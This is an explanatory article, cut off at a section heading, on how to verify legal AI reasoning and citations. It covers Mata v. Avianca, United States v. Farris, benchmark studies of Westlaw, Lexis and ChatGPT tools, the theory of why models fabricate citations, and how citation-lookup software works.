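# Step-by-step verification of legal AI reasoning, and how citation checks fail

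## What has to be checked in a legal answer

Legal AI assistants answer questions of law, draft court papers and review contracts. Each is built on a language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue a passage with likely words. A lawyer can use such a model directly, as a chatbot. Products for law firms usually add retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system first searches a collection of statutes and court decisions and the model then answers from the results. The newer products are legal agents, which work in several steps and call tools such as statute search, so they can plan the research and search again if the first results are poor. Deep Research, an agent that Thomson Reuters presents in *What is Deep Research?*, attaches a log of its searches and reasoning to each report.

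The companies and researchers who build legal AI agents claim that every stage of the work can be verified, from the statute the agent retrieves to the conclusion it draws. In March 2026 Thomson Reuters (2026), which owns the legal database Westlaw, called the output of its assistant CoCounsel Legal "transparent, and verifiable". In April Thomson Reuters (2026) wrote that "every step of its reasoning is grounded in authoritative legal sources", and by August it was promising "verified, traceable legal authority" under every output. *LawThinker* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese legal agent that runs a verification module after every search. Verifying every stage involves several checks, and some are much harder than others.

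The best-known failure of such checking is *Mata v. Avianca*. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury on a flight, and Avianca asked the court to dismiss the suit as filed too late. One of Mata's lawyers, Steven Schwartz, asked ChatGPT for cases to use in the response. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed and filed the response on 1 March 2023 without reading any of the cases it cited. Avianca's lawyers replied that they could not find most of the decisions. The court could not find several of them either and ordered copies. In April the two lawyers submitted excerpts of decisions, and Judge P. Kevin Castel found in his sanctions order of 22 June 2023 that ChatGPT had made up six of those decisions. He imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm under Rule 11, the federal rule that requires lawyers to make a reasonable inquiry into the law before signing a court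 paper. The case made fabricated citations widely known. These are citations to an authority that does not exist, or whose name and reference belong to different cases. They continued after the case, and Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) found more than 1,000 court filings that contain them in *Who Checks the Citations?*.

### What a lawyer asserts by citing

An authority is a statute, regulation or court decision that a lawyer cites as the basis for a legal statement. The statement it is there to support is the proposition. In an American brief the two might look like this:

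> The two-year limit on passengers' claims is "a hard stop." *Ireland v. AMR Corporation*, 20 F. Supp. 3d 341, 347 (E.D.N.Y. 2014) (refusing to extend the limit for an airline's bankruptcy).

The case name comes first. George Ireland sued American Airlines and its parent company after his plane ran off a runway in Kingston, Jamaica. Next is the reporter, the published series in which the decision appears. This decision begins on page 341 of volume 20 of the Federal Supplement, third series. The number 347 is the pincite, the page where the support is said to be. "E.D.N.Y. 2014" means that the federal trial court for the Eastern District of New York decided the case in 2014. The words in quotation marks have to appear on page 347 exactly as quoted, and the parenthetical is the lawyer's summary of what the court did. The citation therefore contains at least six assertions, any of which could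 be false while the others are true.

A genuine citation can still be hard to confirm. Ross (2014) called the limit "a hard stop" in *Ireland v. AMR Corporation et al*, but the copy on Justia, a free website, uses the typescript's own page numbers, which put the words on page 11. A reader with only that copy can confirm the quotation but not the pincite.

The word in front of a citation shows how much support the lawyer claims the source gives. According to *Bluebook Signals Explained* (Miller, 2026), a guide to these words in the standard American citation system, a citation with no introductory word means that the source directly supports the proposition. *See* means that the support is clear but the reader has to make a small inference. *Cf.* means that the source supports a different proposition, close enough to be a useful analogy. Miller's example cites a decision about a broken arm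 for the statement that a broken leg is a serious medical need. A program that only tested whether the page states the proposition would wrongly mark that citation as an error. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026), a study of how well language models check citations, avoids this problem by testing only citations that directly support a legal rule, about 70% of those in its two collections of court papers.

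A statute citation has fewer parts. In a citation to Article 188, paragraph 1, of the Civil Code of the People's Republic of China, the code is the enactment, the article is the numbered provision, and the paragraph serves as the pincite. In the English text on China Justice Observer's *China Laws Portal*, paragraph 1 sets a general three-year limit for bringing a civil claim, unless another law provides otherwise, and paragraph 2 covers when that period starts.

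The easiest check to leave out is which version of the law was in force. The Civil Code took effect on 1 January 2021. Under an older law, the General Principles, the general time limit was two years, as the shipping insurer UK P&I Club explains in *China*. The General Provisions raised it to three years from 1 October 2017, also in an Article 188, but did not revive claims that had already expired. So a claim whose two years began on 1 September 2015 expired in September 2017, while a claim that began two months later had not expired when the limit changed and gained a year. Sources can also be outdated, and the insurer's page evidently predates the Civil Code, because it describes the General Principles as still effective.

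### The form of a legal argument

American law students learn to argue in the order issue, rule, application, conclusion, or IRAC for short. The same argument can be laid out as a syllogism, with a rule and a set of facts as its premises. Designers of legal AI have borrowed both forms, as *LegalGraphRAG* (2026) recounts in its survey of earlier systems. On the day of the sanctions Castel also dismissed Mata's suit, and the core of the reasoning that Castel (2023) gave in *Mata v. Avianca, Inc* fits in four lines:

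- Rule: under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel, a passenger loses the right to damages by not suing within two years of arrival.
- Facts: Mata's flight arrived on 28 August 2019, and Mata sued on 2 February 2022.
- Application: the treaty covers an accident on board an international flight, and the two years ended on 28 August 2021.
- Conclusion: the suit came about five months too late.

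Mata's lawyers argued for a different rule, New York's three-year limit for personal injury suits, which is in subdivision 5 on the New York State Senate's *Section 214* page. If the limit is three years instead of two, the rest of the argument still follows, but the deadline moves to late August 2022 and Mata is in time by more than six months. The New York rule is real, and the lawyers described it correctly. It does not apply because the treaty displaces state law for injuries of this kind, and a reader learns that only by asking which rule governs.

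Applying a rule is usually harder than counting years. Lawyers break the rule into elements and test the facts against each one. *LegalGraphRAG* automates this with a component called the Auditor. It receives the case, a statute, and lists of the elements that the facts prove and disprove, and returns true or false for whether the statute applies. The facts also need evidence. Castel took the flight date from Mata's complaint, and no check on the cited law would have caught an error in that date.

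### The five checks

An argument like this can contain errors in the rule or in how it is applied, and the written argument can differ from the process that actually produced the answer, so there are five things to check.

1. The authority exists and is the one named. One of ChatGPT's inventions in *Mata*, "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", had the reference 925 F.3d 1339, a page in the range of a real decision called *J.D. v. Azar*. The brief's citation to "Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines" went wrong the other way round. The Supreme Court did decide a case of that name in 1996, but the reference in the brief leads to a case brought by the Miccosukee Tribe. A search by page alone may turn up something for "Varghese", and a search by name alone will for "Zicherman", so the check has to match name and reference to each other.

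2. The authority supports the proposition. For a court decision this usually means that the proposition fits the holding, the point of law that the court decided. When a real authority does not support the proposition attached to it, the citation is misgrounded. The *Mata* brief was full of these too, though people mostly remember the invented cases. Of the existing decisions it cited, Castel found only one that supported its proposition and another that did so in part.

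3. The authority is still in force and binding here. George Ireland relied on *New Pentax Film*, a 1996 decision that had allowed extra time after a bankruptcy on almost the same question. Ross held that it no longer controlled. It rested partly on the principle that the later of two conflicting federal laws prevails, and the Montreal Convention, in force since 2003, was now later than the bankruptcy statute. Also, in 1998 the appeals court above Ross, the Second Circuit, had classified the time limit in a way that rules out extensions. Ross had to follow the Second Circuit, and was free to reject a decision from the Eighth Circuit, which covers another part of the country. Castel, in turn, did not have to follow Ross, and adopted the reasoning because it was persuasive.

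4. The authority governs these facts. New York's three-year limit passes the first three checks and fails this one. It is a misapplied authority: real and correctly described, but attached to a case that a different rule controls.

5. The written reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually produced the model's answer. A lawyer can test the other four by reading the law and the facts. This one concerns the model, and reading more cases does not settle it. In one of Verma's tests, GPT-5, an OpenAI model, received a page about competition among Atlantic City casinos and had to judge whether it supported a quotation about reading statements in context. The model approved the citation, with the rationale that the case "explicitly says" something to that effect. The words it went on to quote are not on the page. Whatever led the model to approve, it was not finding them there.

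### Verifiable and verified

When a seller calls each step "verifiable", the word can mean that a reader could check the step or that a machine has already checked it. A linked source only makes it possible for a reader to check. Software creates the link by recognising a citation and connecting it to a document, without testing the sentence the citation is meant to support. If the brief above had cited *Ireland* for the reverse claim, that an airline's bankruptcy does extend the two-year limit, the link would have opened the same opinion. A working link is decent evidence that the authority exists, if the software also compares the names. A person or a machine still has to do the reading needed to check whether the authority supports the claim, is still good law and fits the facts.

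Deep Research carries a written caution that lawyers should always read the sources and verify the results, as the legal technology blog Dewey B Strategic reported in *CoCounsel Legal with Agentic AI and Deep Research* (2025). In the phrase "verified, traceable legal authority", "verified" describes the authority, so the phrase doesn't establish that anyone has checked the step from the authority to the conclusion. Similarly, a research log lets a reader retrace the searches but doesn't establish that they were the right ones.

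A better database is only a partial solution. *Deterministic Legal Agents* (2025) proposes one that lets a program explicitly query each provision's validity dates and origin, but concludes that this is "not sufficient on its own", because a language model plans the queries and writes up the results.

A pincite that opens at the right page can reduce a long search to a minute's reading, but the reader still has to read the page and act on what they find. Schwartz testified that he had looked for the full "Varghese" decision and could not find it, yet the court still received the case.

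### How to measure a checker

A checker is any program or model that tests a citation or reasoning step produced by a person or another program. Checkers make mistakes, so a machine check means little without error rates. The three most important measures are recall, the false positive rate and precision. Recall is the share of real errors that the checker flags. The false positive rate is the share of correct citations that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are real errors.

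Precision can be poor even when recall and the false positive rate both look respectable. Verma took citations from legal briefs and changed only the page number, so that the cited page no longer supported the proposition. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 82.7% of these errors and wrongly flagged 11.9% of the unaltered citations. At those rates, in a filing with 200 citations, ten of them with a wrong page, the model would catch about eight of the ten errors and wrongly flag about 23 of the 190 good citations. Precision would be roughly 27%, or almost three false alarms for every real error found. If 50 of the 200 citations were bad, precision would be about 70%.

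This is why the mix of good and bad citations in a test matters. Liu and colleagues report that GPT-5, working as an agent with access to legal databases, had a recall of 84.4% but an F1 score of 55.0%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so these figures imply a precision of about 41%, meaning that about 59% of the agent's flags were false alarms. Roughly a quarter of the citations in the test set contained a planted or model-made error. A careful lawyer's brief should contain a far smaller share of errors, so if the agent's recall and false positive rate stayed the same, even more of its flags would be false alarms.

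## How wrong citations arise, with and without a legal database

The errors a checker has to find depend on how the system produced the answer. A language model that writes without searching often gets the reference itself wrong. A tool with a legal database mostly cites real documents, and its errors tend to be in how it describes them.

### Writing a citation without a search

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the text so far, and adds one, usually a likely one, to the text. It produces a reference such as "995 F.2d 348" by the same process, which doesn't involve looking up volume 995.

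Much of a citation follows patterns that a model can learn from examples. A reporter's abbreviation follows a volume number, an appeals court and a year go in the brackets, and volume 995 of the Federal Reporter's second series goes with 1993. But the page on which a case begins depends on how many pages the earlier decisions in the volume filled, so a model can only get it right if the number was in the training text and the model memorized it well enough. Otherwise the model gives many numbers about the same probability and still outputs one of them.

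In a drafting experiment by Liu and colleagues, a ChatGPT model wrote "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348, 352–53 (2d Cir. 1993)". The form is perfect, the year fits the volume, and the pincite falls a few pages after the start, as pincites do. But page 348 of that volume belongs to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a mathematical argument that ordinary training leads to errors like this, even if the training text contains no errors. They compare two tasks. One is to generate a valid statement. The other is to sort statements into valid ones and errors, in a test where half the examples are valid statements drawn from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can do the sorting. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors. The model accepts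 a statement as valid if it would generate that statement with a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors in the set. Kalai and colleagues prove that

> generation error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The generation error rate is the probability that the model outputs something in E. The ratio |V|/|E| is small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones, as with page numbers. The last term, δ, measures calibration. It is the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the 1/|E| threshold and the share of the training distribution that does. Standard training on text tends to make δ small.

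The inequality comes from adding up the two mistakes the sorter can make, which are accepting errors and rejecting valid statements. Each error it accepts has a probability above 1/|E|, so the accepted share of E is at most the probability that the model outputs one of those errors. The share of valid text it rejects exceeds the share of the model's output below the threshold by at most δ. The output below the threshold consists of errors and valid statements, and the valid statements contribute at most |V|/|E| because each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The factor of two arises because each half of the test counts for half of the misclassification rate.

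Suppose a model can't distinguish the correct first page of an obscure case from 999 wrong ones. It then misclassifies about 50% of references, no better than chance, and by the inequality its generation error rate is close to 100%. If it misclassifies only 5%, its generation error rate is at least about 10%, less the two small terms.

For facts without any pattern, Kalai and colleagues derive a more concrete lower bound on the error rate, which should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of people's birthdays appear once, a model that has had only this training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Citations for rarely cited cases are much like birthdays, while the citation for *Miranda v. Arizona* appears in a huge number of documents.

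This does not make fabricated citations inevitable. A program that answers from a fixed list and otherwise outputs "I don't know" never fabricates a citation. The inequality applies to any model, but it is a strong constraint only on a well-calibrated one, usually a base model, which has had only the first stage of training on text. Companies then train the model further, partly to reduce false statements. Kalai and colleagues argue that errors persist after this second stage because of how developers score their models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular tests they reviewed gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

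Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is p − 9(1 − p), which is positive only if p is above 90%. This scoring is closer to a lawyer's position, since a missing citation weakens a brief but an invented one can bring a sanction. Their argument about scoring is less secure than the inequality, because they support it with reasoning about incentives and their review of tests, and did not train a model under the alternative scoring to see whether it made fewer errors.

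### Eight generations of ChatGPT

Liu and colleagues tested whether better models had eliminated the problem in practice. They gave the same 92 prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT models, from the first GPT-3.5 model to GPT-5.1, each of which had been the default for free users. The prompts asked for documents like those in which courts had found fabricated citations, and the models produced over 8,000 case citations. Liu and colleagues looked up every one in Westlaw and in CourtListener, a free collection of court opinions. They counted a citation as hallucinated only if it was fabricated, which included real references given under the wrong case name.

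The rate was around 25% for the GPT-3.5 models and fell to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024. It then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. The difference between the last two is very unlikely to be due to sampling chance (p = 0.001).

Even a low rate of fabrication per citation can add up over a whole brief. If errors occurred independently, a brief with 20 citations would have a 22% chance of containing at least one fabricated citation at a rate of 1.23%, and a 74% chance at 6.57%. Newer models also put more citations into each document.

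They also cite less famous cases. The typical case in the GPT-3.5 documents was a landmark cited by more than 500 later decisions, while the median for one GPT-4o model was 105. Obscurity can't explain the differences between the models, even though obscure cases are harder to look up and the argument about rare facts suggests that models should get them wrong more often. GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmarks and got a quarter of its citations wrong, while the GPT-4o models cited a much wider range of cases with far fewer errors. Liu and colleagues do not establish why GPT-5.1 did worse.

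All these rates are lower bounds on the share of bad citations, because a real case with the right reference passed the test even if it didn't support the claim, the quotation was invented or the pincite was wrong. The series also ends in late 2025. *Commit or Abstain?* (October 2026), a paper on how models respond when the right authority is missing, still relies on the GPT-5.1 figure for the trend, so the rate for 2026 models is an open question. The number of incidents has clearly grown. The same paper cites a public tracker with 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants drafted with AI over that time, so the tracker can't give an error rate.

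### Inside a tool that searches first

Retrieval-augmented generation lets a model look up sources, which removes much of the need to reproduce references from training. But Kalai and colleagues point out that right-or-wrong scoring still rewards guessing when the search fails to produce a confident answer.

A typical tool turns the question into a query, searches the collection, ranks the results, selects passages, writes an answer and attaches links. Each stage can introduce an error that the later ones pass on. Most of the known examples come from *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), which tested three commercial products in spring 2024: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI from Thomson Reuters. The researchers could see which documents a product had retrieved but not which passages the model received, so matching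 an error to a stage is partly guesswork.

Errors can begin with the query, because identifying the legal issue takes legal reasoning. One bar exam question asked whether a court should grant an airline's motion to dismiss a wrongful death suit after a plane crash. Ask Practical Law AI retrieved material about motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases. The legal issue was negligence, a term that a search based on the question's wording could easily miss.

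A wrong citation can also arise from a mistake in the question. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The tool answered with *Luther v. Locke*, a real case decided by a different judge. In their main test, errors of this sort were rare, and Lexis+ AI and the Westlaw tool often corrected the user. By contrast, *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) reports that research-built systems produced high rates of unsupported claims on hand-written questions with false premises. The risk is probably greatest for people without a lawyer, who often describe their problem in terms of popular misconceptions about the law. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) predicts that the most likely outcome is an answer based on the misconception, which it also considers the most worrying outcome.

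The next step is search, which works largely by similarity of text. When asked to define the "moral wrong doctrine", Lexis+ AI relied on a source that defines moral turpitude. The phrases sound alike, but the doctrine concerns defendants who were mistaken about the facts, and moral turpitude is an unrelated legal term. A search that returns the wrong document usually also misses the right one, and readers can't tell from the answer that it is missing.

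Similarity is also a poor way to rank decisions by authority, because two decisions can discuss the same point in nearly the same words when only one of them binds the court. Lexis+ AI produced the claim that the Eleventh Circuit had not settled what an employee must prove about the cause of retaliation for taking family or medical leave. It cited *Lapham v. Walgreen Co.*, the most recent controlling decision, but contrasted it with two older lower-court rulings. A lawyer would have put *Lapham* first and dropped the others.

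Selecting passages is risky because opinions describe a great deal of law that they don't endorse. Lexis+ AI reported that Missouri makes it a crime to camp on state land without permission, citing *Byrd v. State*, but that opinion strikes down the law it describes. Ask Practical Law AI made a similar error when asked whether the Fifth Circuit allows a ban on gun purchases by people under domestic violence restraining orders. It answered yes, citing an article that describes the federal ban but then explains that the Fifth Circuit had held it unconstitutional. The tool had given the national rule for the one region where it did not hold. The Supreme Court reversed the Fifth Circuit that June, a few months after the test, which made the tool's answer roughly right.

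The model can misread a passage even when it retrieves the right one. The Westlaw tool stated that under *Robers v. United States* a lender who receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan has recovered part of the lost money, but the Supreme Court held the opposite. The tool also stated that a court had recognized players' ownership of digital goods in the game Second Life, when the court was only describing what the game's maker had announced. Legal opinions contain a lot of text that is not the court's own view, such as the losing side's arguments and the ruling under appeal, and the tools regularly confused this text with the court's view.

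The last stage attaches the links. In many answers, the Westlaw tool stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the product generated the text first, added citations in a second pass, and left out any case with a red flag in KeyCite, Westlaw's citator (a service that records how later decisions have treated a case). If so, the filter removed the citation to the overruled case but left its rule in the answer, so readers had no link to check for the claim most likely to be false.

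An answer can also state the law correctly but cite the wrong source for it. In an invented example from Magesh and colleagues, the statement that the Constitution protects same-sex marriage is followed by a citation to *Miranda v. Arizona*, which is about police questioning. Real errors are harder to catch than this one. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) said the Westlaw and Lexis tools often cited cases that "do not stand for the principles" they were cited to support.

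For each hallucinated answer, Magesh and colleagues recorded the likely causes. An answer could have several, so the columns don't add up to 100%.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source did not apply to the question | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Error in reading or reasoning | 28% | 61% | 49% |
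| Agreement with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

The Westlaw tool often retrieved documents that looked relevant, and its main problem was how the model used them. Better search would probably have helped Lexis+ AI more.

### The 2024 test and the dispute over it

Magesh and colleagues, mostly based at Stanford, wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before running the test, so they couldn't pick questions afterwards to suit a conclusion. There were 80 general research questions, 70 about a particular jurisdiction or a change in the law, 22 with a false premise, and 30 about simple facts such as who wrote an opinion. People graded every answer. Another grader, working only from the written criteria, regraded 48 answers and agreed with the original label 85% of the time.

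An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or falsely asserted that a source supported a statement, so the term covers much more than invented cases. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about 17% of questions, and the Westlaw tool on about 33%. GPT-4 without search hallucinated more often than all three. Lexis+ AI was accurate on 65% of questions, the Westlaw tool on just over 40%, and Ask Practical Law AI on fewer than 20%, because it gave incomplete answers to most questions. The Westlaw tool also wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, and a longer answer contains more statements that could be false.

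The first version of the study, released in May 2024, left out the Westlaw tool. It compared Lexis+ AI with Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only practice guides and articles by Thomson Reuters's own lawyers. The legal technology blog LawSites reported that critics called this unfair. Thomson Reuters replied that Practical Law was not intended for researching primary law, and that Westlaw's tool was "the right tool for this work". Daniel Ho, one of the researchers, said that the company had turned down three requests for access to that tool. Thomson Reuters then gave the researchers access, and they found that the Westlaw tool hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

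The critics had a point about one example. The study showed Ask Practical Law AI accepting the premise that Justice Ginsburg had dissented from the Supreme Court's decision on same-sex marriage, when she had joined the majority. When Greg Lambert of the law firm Jackson Walker put the same question to the Westlaw tool, it corrected the premise. But the example was not part of the results. According to a footnote in the preprint, *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), the researchers had run it as a trial before they built the set of questions.

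LexisNexis's product chief, Jeff Pfeifer, objected on different grounds. He told LawSites that the company's own analysis found a much lower rate, and that a new version released in late April addressed many of the problems. He also stood by the claim that Lexis+ AI delivers "hallucination-free linked legal citations". That claim meant that the cited authority existed, but the researchers also checked whether it supported the answer.

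The 17% and 33% figures are out of date. They describe products from early 2024 on questions that the researchers had made deliberately hard, and Magesh and colleagues say they did not set out to estimate the rate in everyday use. LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) calls it "foolish and cringe" to cite them against current products. It also traces how sellers lowered their promises. LexisNexis changed the title of a blog post from "Hallucination-Free" to "Trustworthy" linked citations and removed the paragraph that repeated the claim. By then a lawyer had quoted that paragraph to a court in defense of a bad filing, and had to pay $3,500.

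### Later tests of commercial tools

No later test repeats the Stanford design on the current Westlaw and Lexis assistants. The most similar is *VLAIR*, an October 2025 report on legal research by Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems. It compared three specialist products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, with ChatGPT and with practicing lawyers who could use any resource except generative AI. Law firms supplied 200 questions, and lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. The answers date from July 2025.

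The specialist products scored 78% to 81% for accuracy, and ChatGPT scored 80%. For citing relevant and valid sources, the specialists averaged six points more than ChatGPT. A legal database therefore made little difference to accuracy and a modest difference to citation quality. However, ChatGPT searched the web, so these results don't compare a database with a model's memory alone. Scores fell by an average of 14 points on the 14 questions that involved the law of more than one jurisdiction. On the overall score, which combined accuracy, sources and presentation, the lawyers got 69% and the AI products got 74% to 78%.

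These accuracy scores can't be turned into hallucination rates. Graders could give partial credit, so 80% accuracy does not mean that a fifth of the answers were false. Sellers could also withdraw before publication, and at least one major seller took part and then kept its results private, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025). If sellers tend to withdraw after poor results, the published scores overstate the accuracy of the market as a whole.

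*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) did get results for Westlaw and Lexis, on a narrower task. Both companies sell tools that survey the law of all fifty states. The Stanford team asked the tools 1,647 yes-or-no questions about whether a given state's unemployment insurance law has a given feature, and compared the answers with tables that government lawyers had compiled. Westlaw's tool was right 58% of the time and Lexis+ AI 64%.

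The Westlaw tool found 91% of the provisions in the tables, but only half of its "yes" answers were right. Asked whether Alaska allows the state to recover food stamp debts from unemployment payments, it answered yes and cited unrelated sections. Lexis+ AI was right in 69% of its "yes" answers but found only 29% of the provisions. A lawyer can catch a false "yes" by opening the citation, but a missing provision leaves nothing to check, so a lawyer who verified every citation from Lexis+ AI would still have an incomplete survey.

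The comparison is imperfect for several reasons. Westlaw's tool accepted only 300 characters per query, so Afane and colleagues had to cut the background they gave it. The government tables also had omissions. When the researchers corrected for these, the accuracy of STARA, a research tool that some of them had helped build, rose from 83% to 92%. They did not make the same corrections for the commercial tools, which had too many errors to review. Some of the "errors" by Westlaw and Lexis may therefore have been correct answers. This seems unlikely to close a gap of around 20 points, since the corrections raised STARA's accuracy by only nine.

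An August 2026 study by Das and colleagues shows how much a system's components affect the reliability of its answers. They combined two search methods with four language models, none of them a commercial legal product, and asked 317 questions about European data protection law and a French-language civil code. They broke each answer into claims and checked each one against reference material. Between 8% and 48% of answers contained at least one unsupported claim, depending on the system and the body of law.

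On data protection questions, the system with the lowest share of unsupported claims, 1.5%, paired GPT-5 with a keyword search. But it made about 18 claims per answer, and 20% of its answers contained at least one unsupported claim. When Das and colleagues replaced the keyword search with a search by similarity of meaning, that 20% rose to 36%. The same change helped the older GPT-4, whose share of answers with an unsupported claim fell from 31% to 20%. A buyer therefore can't infer a product's error rate from its model alone or its search method alone.

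*When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026) describes Thomson Reuters' in-house test of its current assistant, CoCounsel Legal. Experienced attorneys reviewed the assistant's work on 50 tasks that would each take a lawyer about six hours. It needed less than eight minutes per task, and on nearly 40% of the tasks the attorneys preferred its answer to one written by an expert. Alexander, who is responsible for CoCounsel's reliability, acknowledges that a real case attached to a claim it doesn't support "can be more dangerous" than a fabricated case, because everything about it looks right. The test sorts citations into several grades of this error, so the company presumably has error rates, but the article doesn't include any.

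### United States v. Farris

One such error appeared in a court filing in a Kentucky criminal appeal. John Farris pleaded guilty to drug charges, and the trial judge found that Farris had played a leading role. Under section 3B1.1 of the federal Sentencing Guidelines, that finding raised his offense level, which is used to set the recommended sentence. Farris appealed the increase, represented by Steven Howe, a lawyer the court had appointed at public expense.

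Howe filed an opening brief and a reply. As the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026) recounts, the judges first became suspicious because of a file name. The opening brief had arrived as "CoCounsel Skill Results", after the AI assistant in Westlaw. They then found three quotations that did not appear in the sources cited for them:

- The brief quoted the official commentary on section 3B1.1 as stating that presence at an offense, or knowledge of it, does not make someone a participant.
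- It quoted *United States v. Washington* as holding that "simply facilitating the offense without exercising decision-making authority is insufficient", and told the court that it had reversed an increase like Farris's in that case.
- It quoted *United States v. Anthony* as finding no evidence that the defendant had directed or supervised anyone.

All three authorities are real. The judges searched for the quoted words elsewhere, in case Howe had mixed up his sources, but found nothing similar in any relevant authority. The descriptions of the two cases were also wrong. In *Washington*, the court had upheld the increase. In *Anthony*, it had set one aside, but only because of how the trial court had counted the people involved. That issue had no bearing on Farris, and the defendant in *Anthony* had admitted to being a director and supervisor.

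On 23 February 2026 the court ordered Howe to explain. He answered that a staff member had uploaded trial court documents to CoCounsel to get a first draft, which he then worked on for six hours. He had done the same for the reply. His office had acquired CoCounsel in August 2025, and he had not used it for an appeal brief before. He admitted that AI had produced the false quotations, that his briefs misrepresented both cases, and that he had not properly checked the draft. He had never faced discipline in 40 years of practice.

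On 3 April, the court decided that Howe would not be paid for the appeal. It removed him from the case, ordered a new lawyer and new briefs, and sent its opinion to the Kentucky Bar Association and to the chief judge, who would consider discipline. Farris, who had done nothing wrong in the appeal, had to wait longer for a decision on his sentence.

The tool and the lawyer failed in different ways. According to Howe, the tool invented three quotations and attributed them to real authorities. It very likely misdescribed the two cases too, but this is uncertain because Howe had edited the same file for hours and the opinion does not reproduce the original draft. The opinion also does not establish which stage failed. CoCounsel might have retrieved *Washington* and misread it, or written the sentence first and then found a case to cite for it. One brief can't show how often the product makes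 such errors. The Sixth Circuit cited Magesh and colleagues as a warning about tools from trusted companies, but they had tested earlier products, as LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) cautions.

Howe failed to compare the draft with the cases. The cited reference leads to *Washington*, which upholds the increase a page or two before the page the brief cites. Searching the opinion for the quoted words would have taken seconds and found nothing. The court also faulted him for leaving staff to supervise the AI's work, and held that citing real authorities "does not absolve him". A check limited to whether each authority exists would have passed all three citations.

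At least one other person skipped this step after Howe. *Commit or Abstain?* mentions a federal court that in October 2026 reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

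## Checking that the authority exists and is the one named

Looking up whether a cited case exists takes little legal judgment, so a program can do most of it. According to Verma, database lookups can catch most invented cases like those in *Mata*. A successful lookup is good evidence that a case exists, but a failed one is much weaker evidence that it doesn't, because no database of American case law is complete.

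### The lookup, step by step

CourtListener, the free collection of court opinions, has a lookup service that other programs can call. Its documentation, Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup and Verification API*, puts the database at about 18.1 million citations. A full check built on such a service has five steps:

1. Extract the citations. The program finds every string in the document that looks like a citation. CourtListener does this with Eyecite, a tool whose developers analyzed more than 50 million citations to learn the abbreviations that lawyers use for reporters.
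2. Normalize them. The program rewrites each citation in its standard form, so "576 US 644" becomes "576 U.S. 644". Some abbreviations have several readings. "1 H. 150" could refer to Handy's Ohio Reports, the Hawaii Reports or Hill's New York Reports.
3. Query the database. The program searches for the volume, reporter and first page. It may find one case, several cases or none, or the reporter itself may be unknown, as in "33 Umbrella 422". For "1 H. 150" it finds two cases, one from Ohio and one from Hawaii.
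4. Compare the details. The program compares the name, court and year in the database with those in the document.
5. Return a result: match, mismatch or not found.

CourtListener's service covers the first three steps. It returns the record of the case but doesn't compare the name in the record with the name in the citation, so a tool that accepted every hit would approve "Boone v. Vinson, 15 F.3d 1338". The case at 15 F.3d 1338 is *Cinel v. Connick*, and Liu and colleagues attached the wrong name to it as a test.

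The program can't require names to match exactly, because a brief may say "FOP Lodge No. 89" where the database has "Fraternal Order of Police Lodge No. 89". It needs a measure of similarity and a cutoff loose enough to accept ordinary abbreviations but strict enough to reject a different case with a similar name. Typos are borderline. One brief in the collection that Liu and colleagues used cites "Fuentes v. Shervin" for *Fuentes v. Shevin*, which is technically a mismatch but obviously the same case.

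A mismatch can also look like a failed lookup. In the drafting experiment, ChatGPT attached the name "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas" to 995 F.2d 348, a page that belongs to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* *Malcolm* begins two pages earlier, according to a citation in an asbestos ruling from the New York Courts, so a program that searches by first page would probably return "not found" for page 348. To return "mismatch", it would need data on which pages each case covers. The difference matters because a mismatch proves that something in the citation is wrong, while "not found" only means that someone has to keep looking.

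The service also does not look up statutes, law journals or short references such as *id.*, which means "the same source as before". It handles at most 250 citations per request, but the longest brief that Liu and colleagues collected had more than 1,000.

### Why "not found" does not mean "fabricated"

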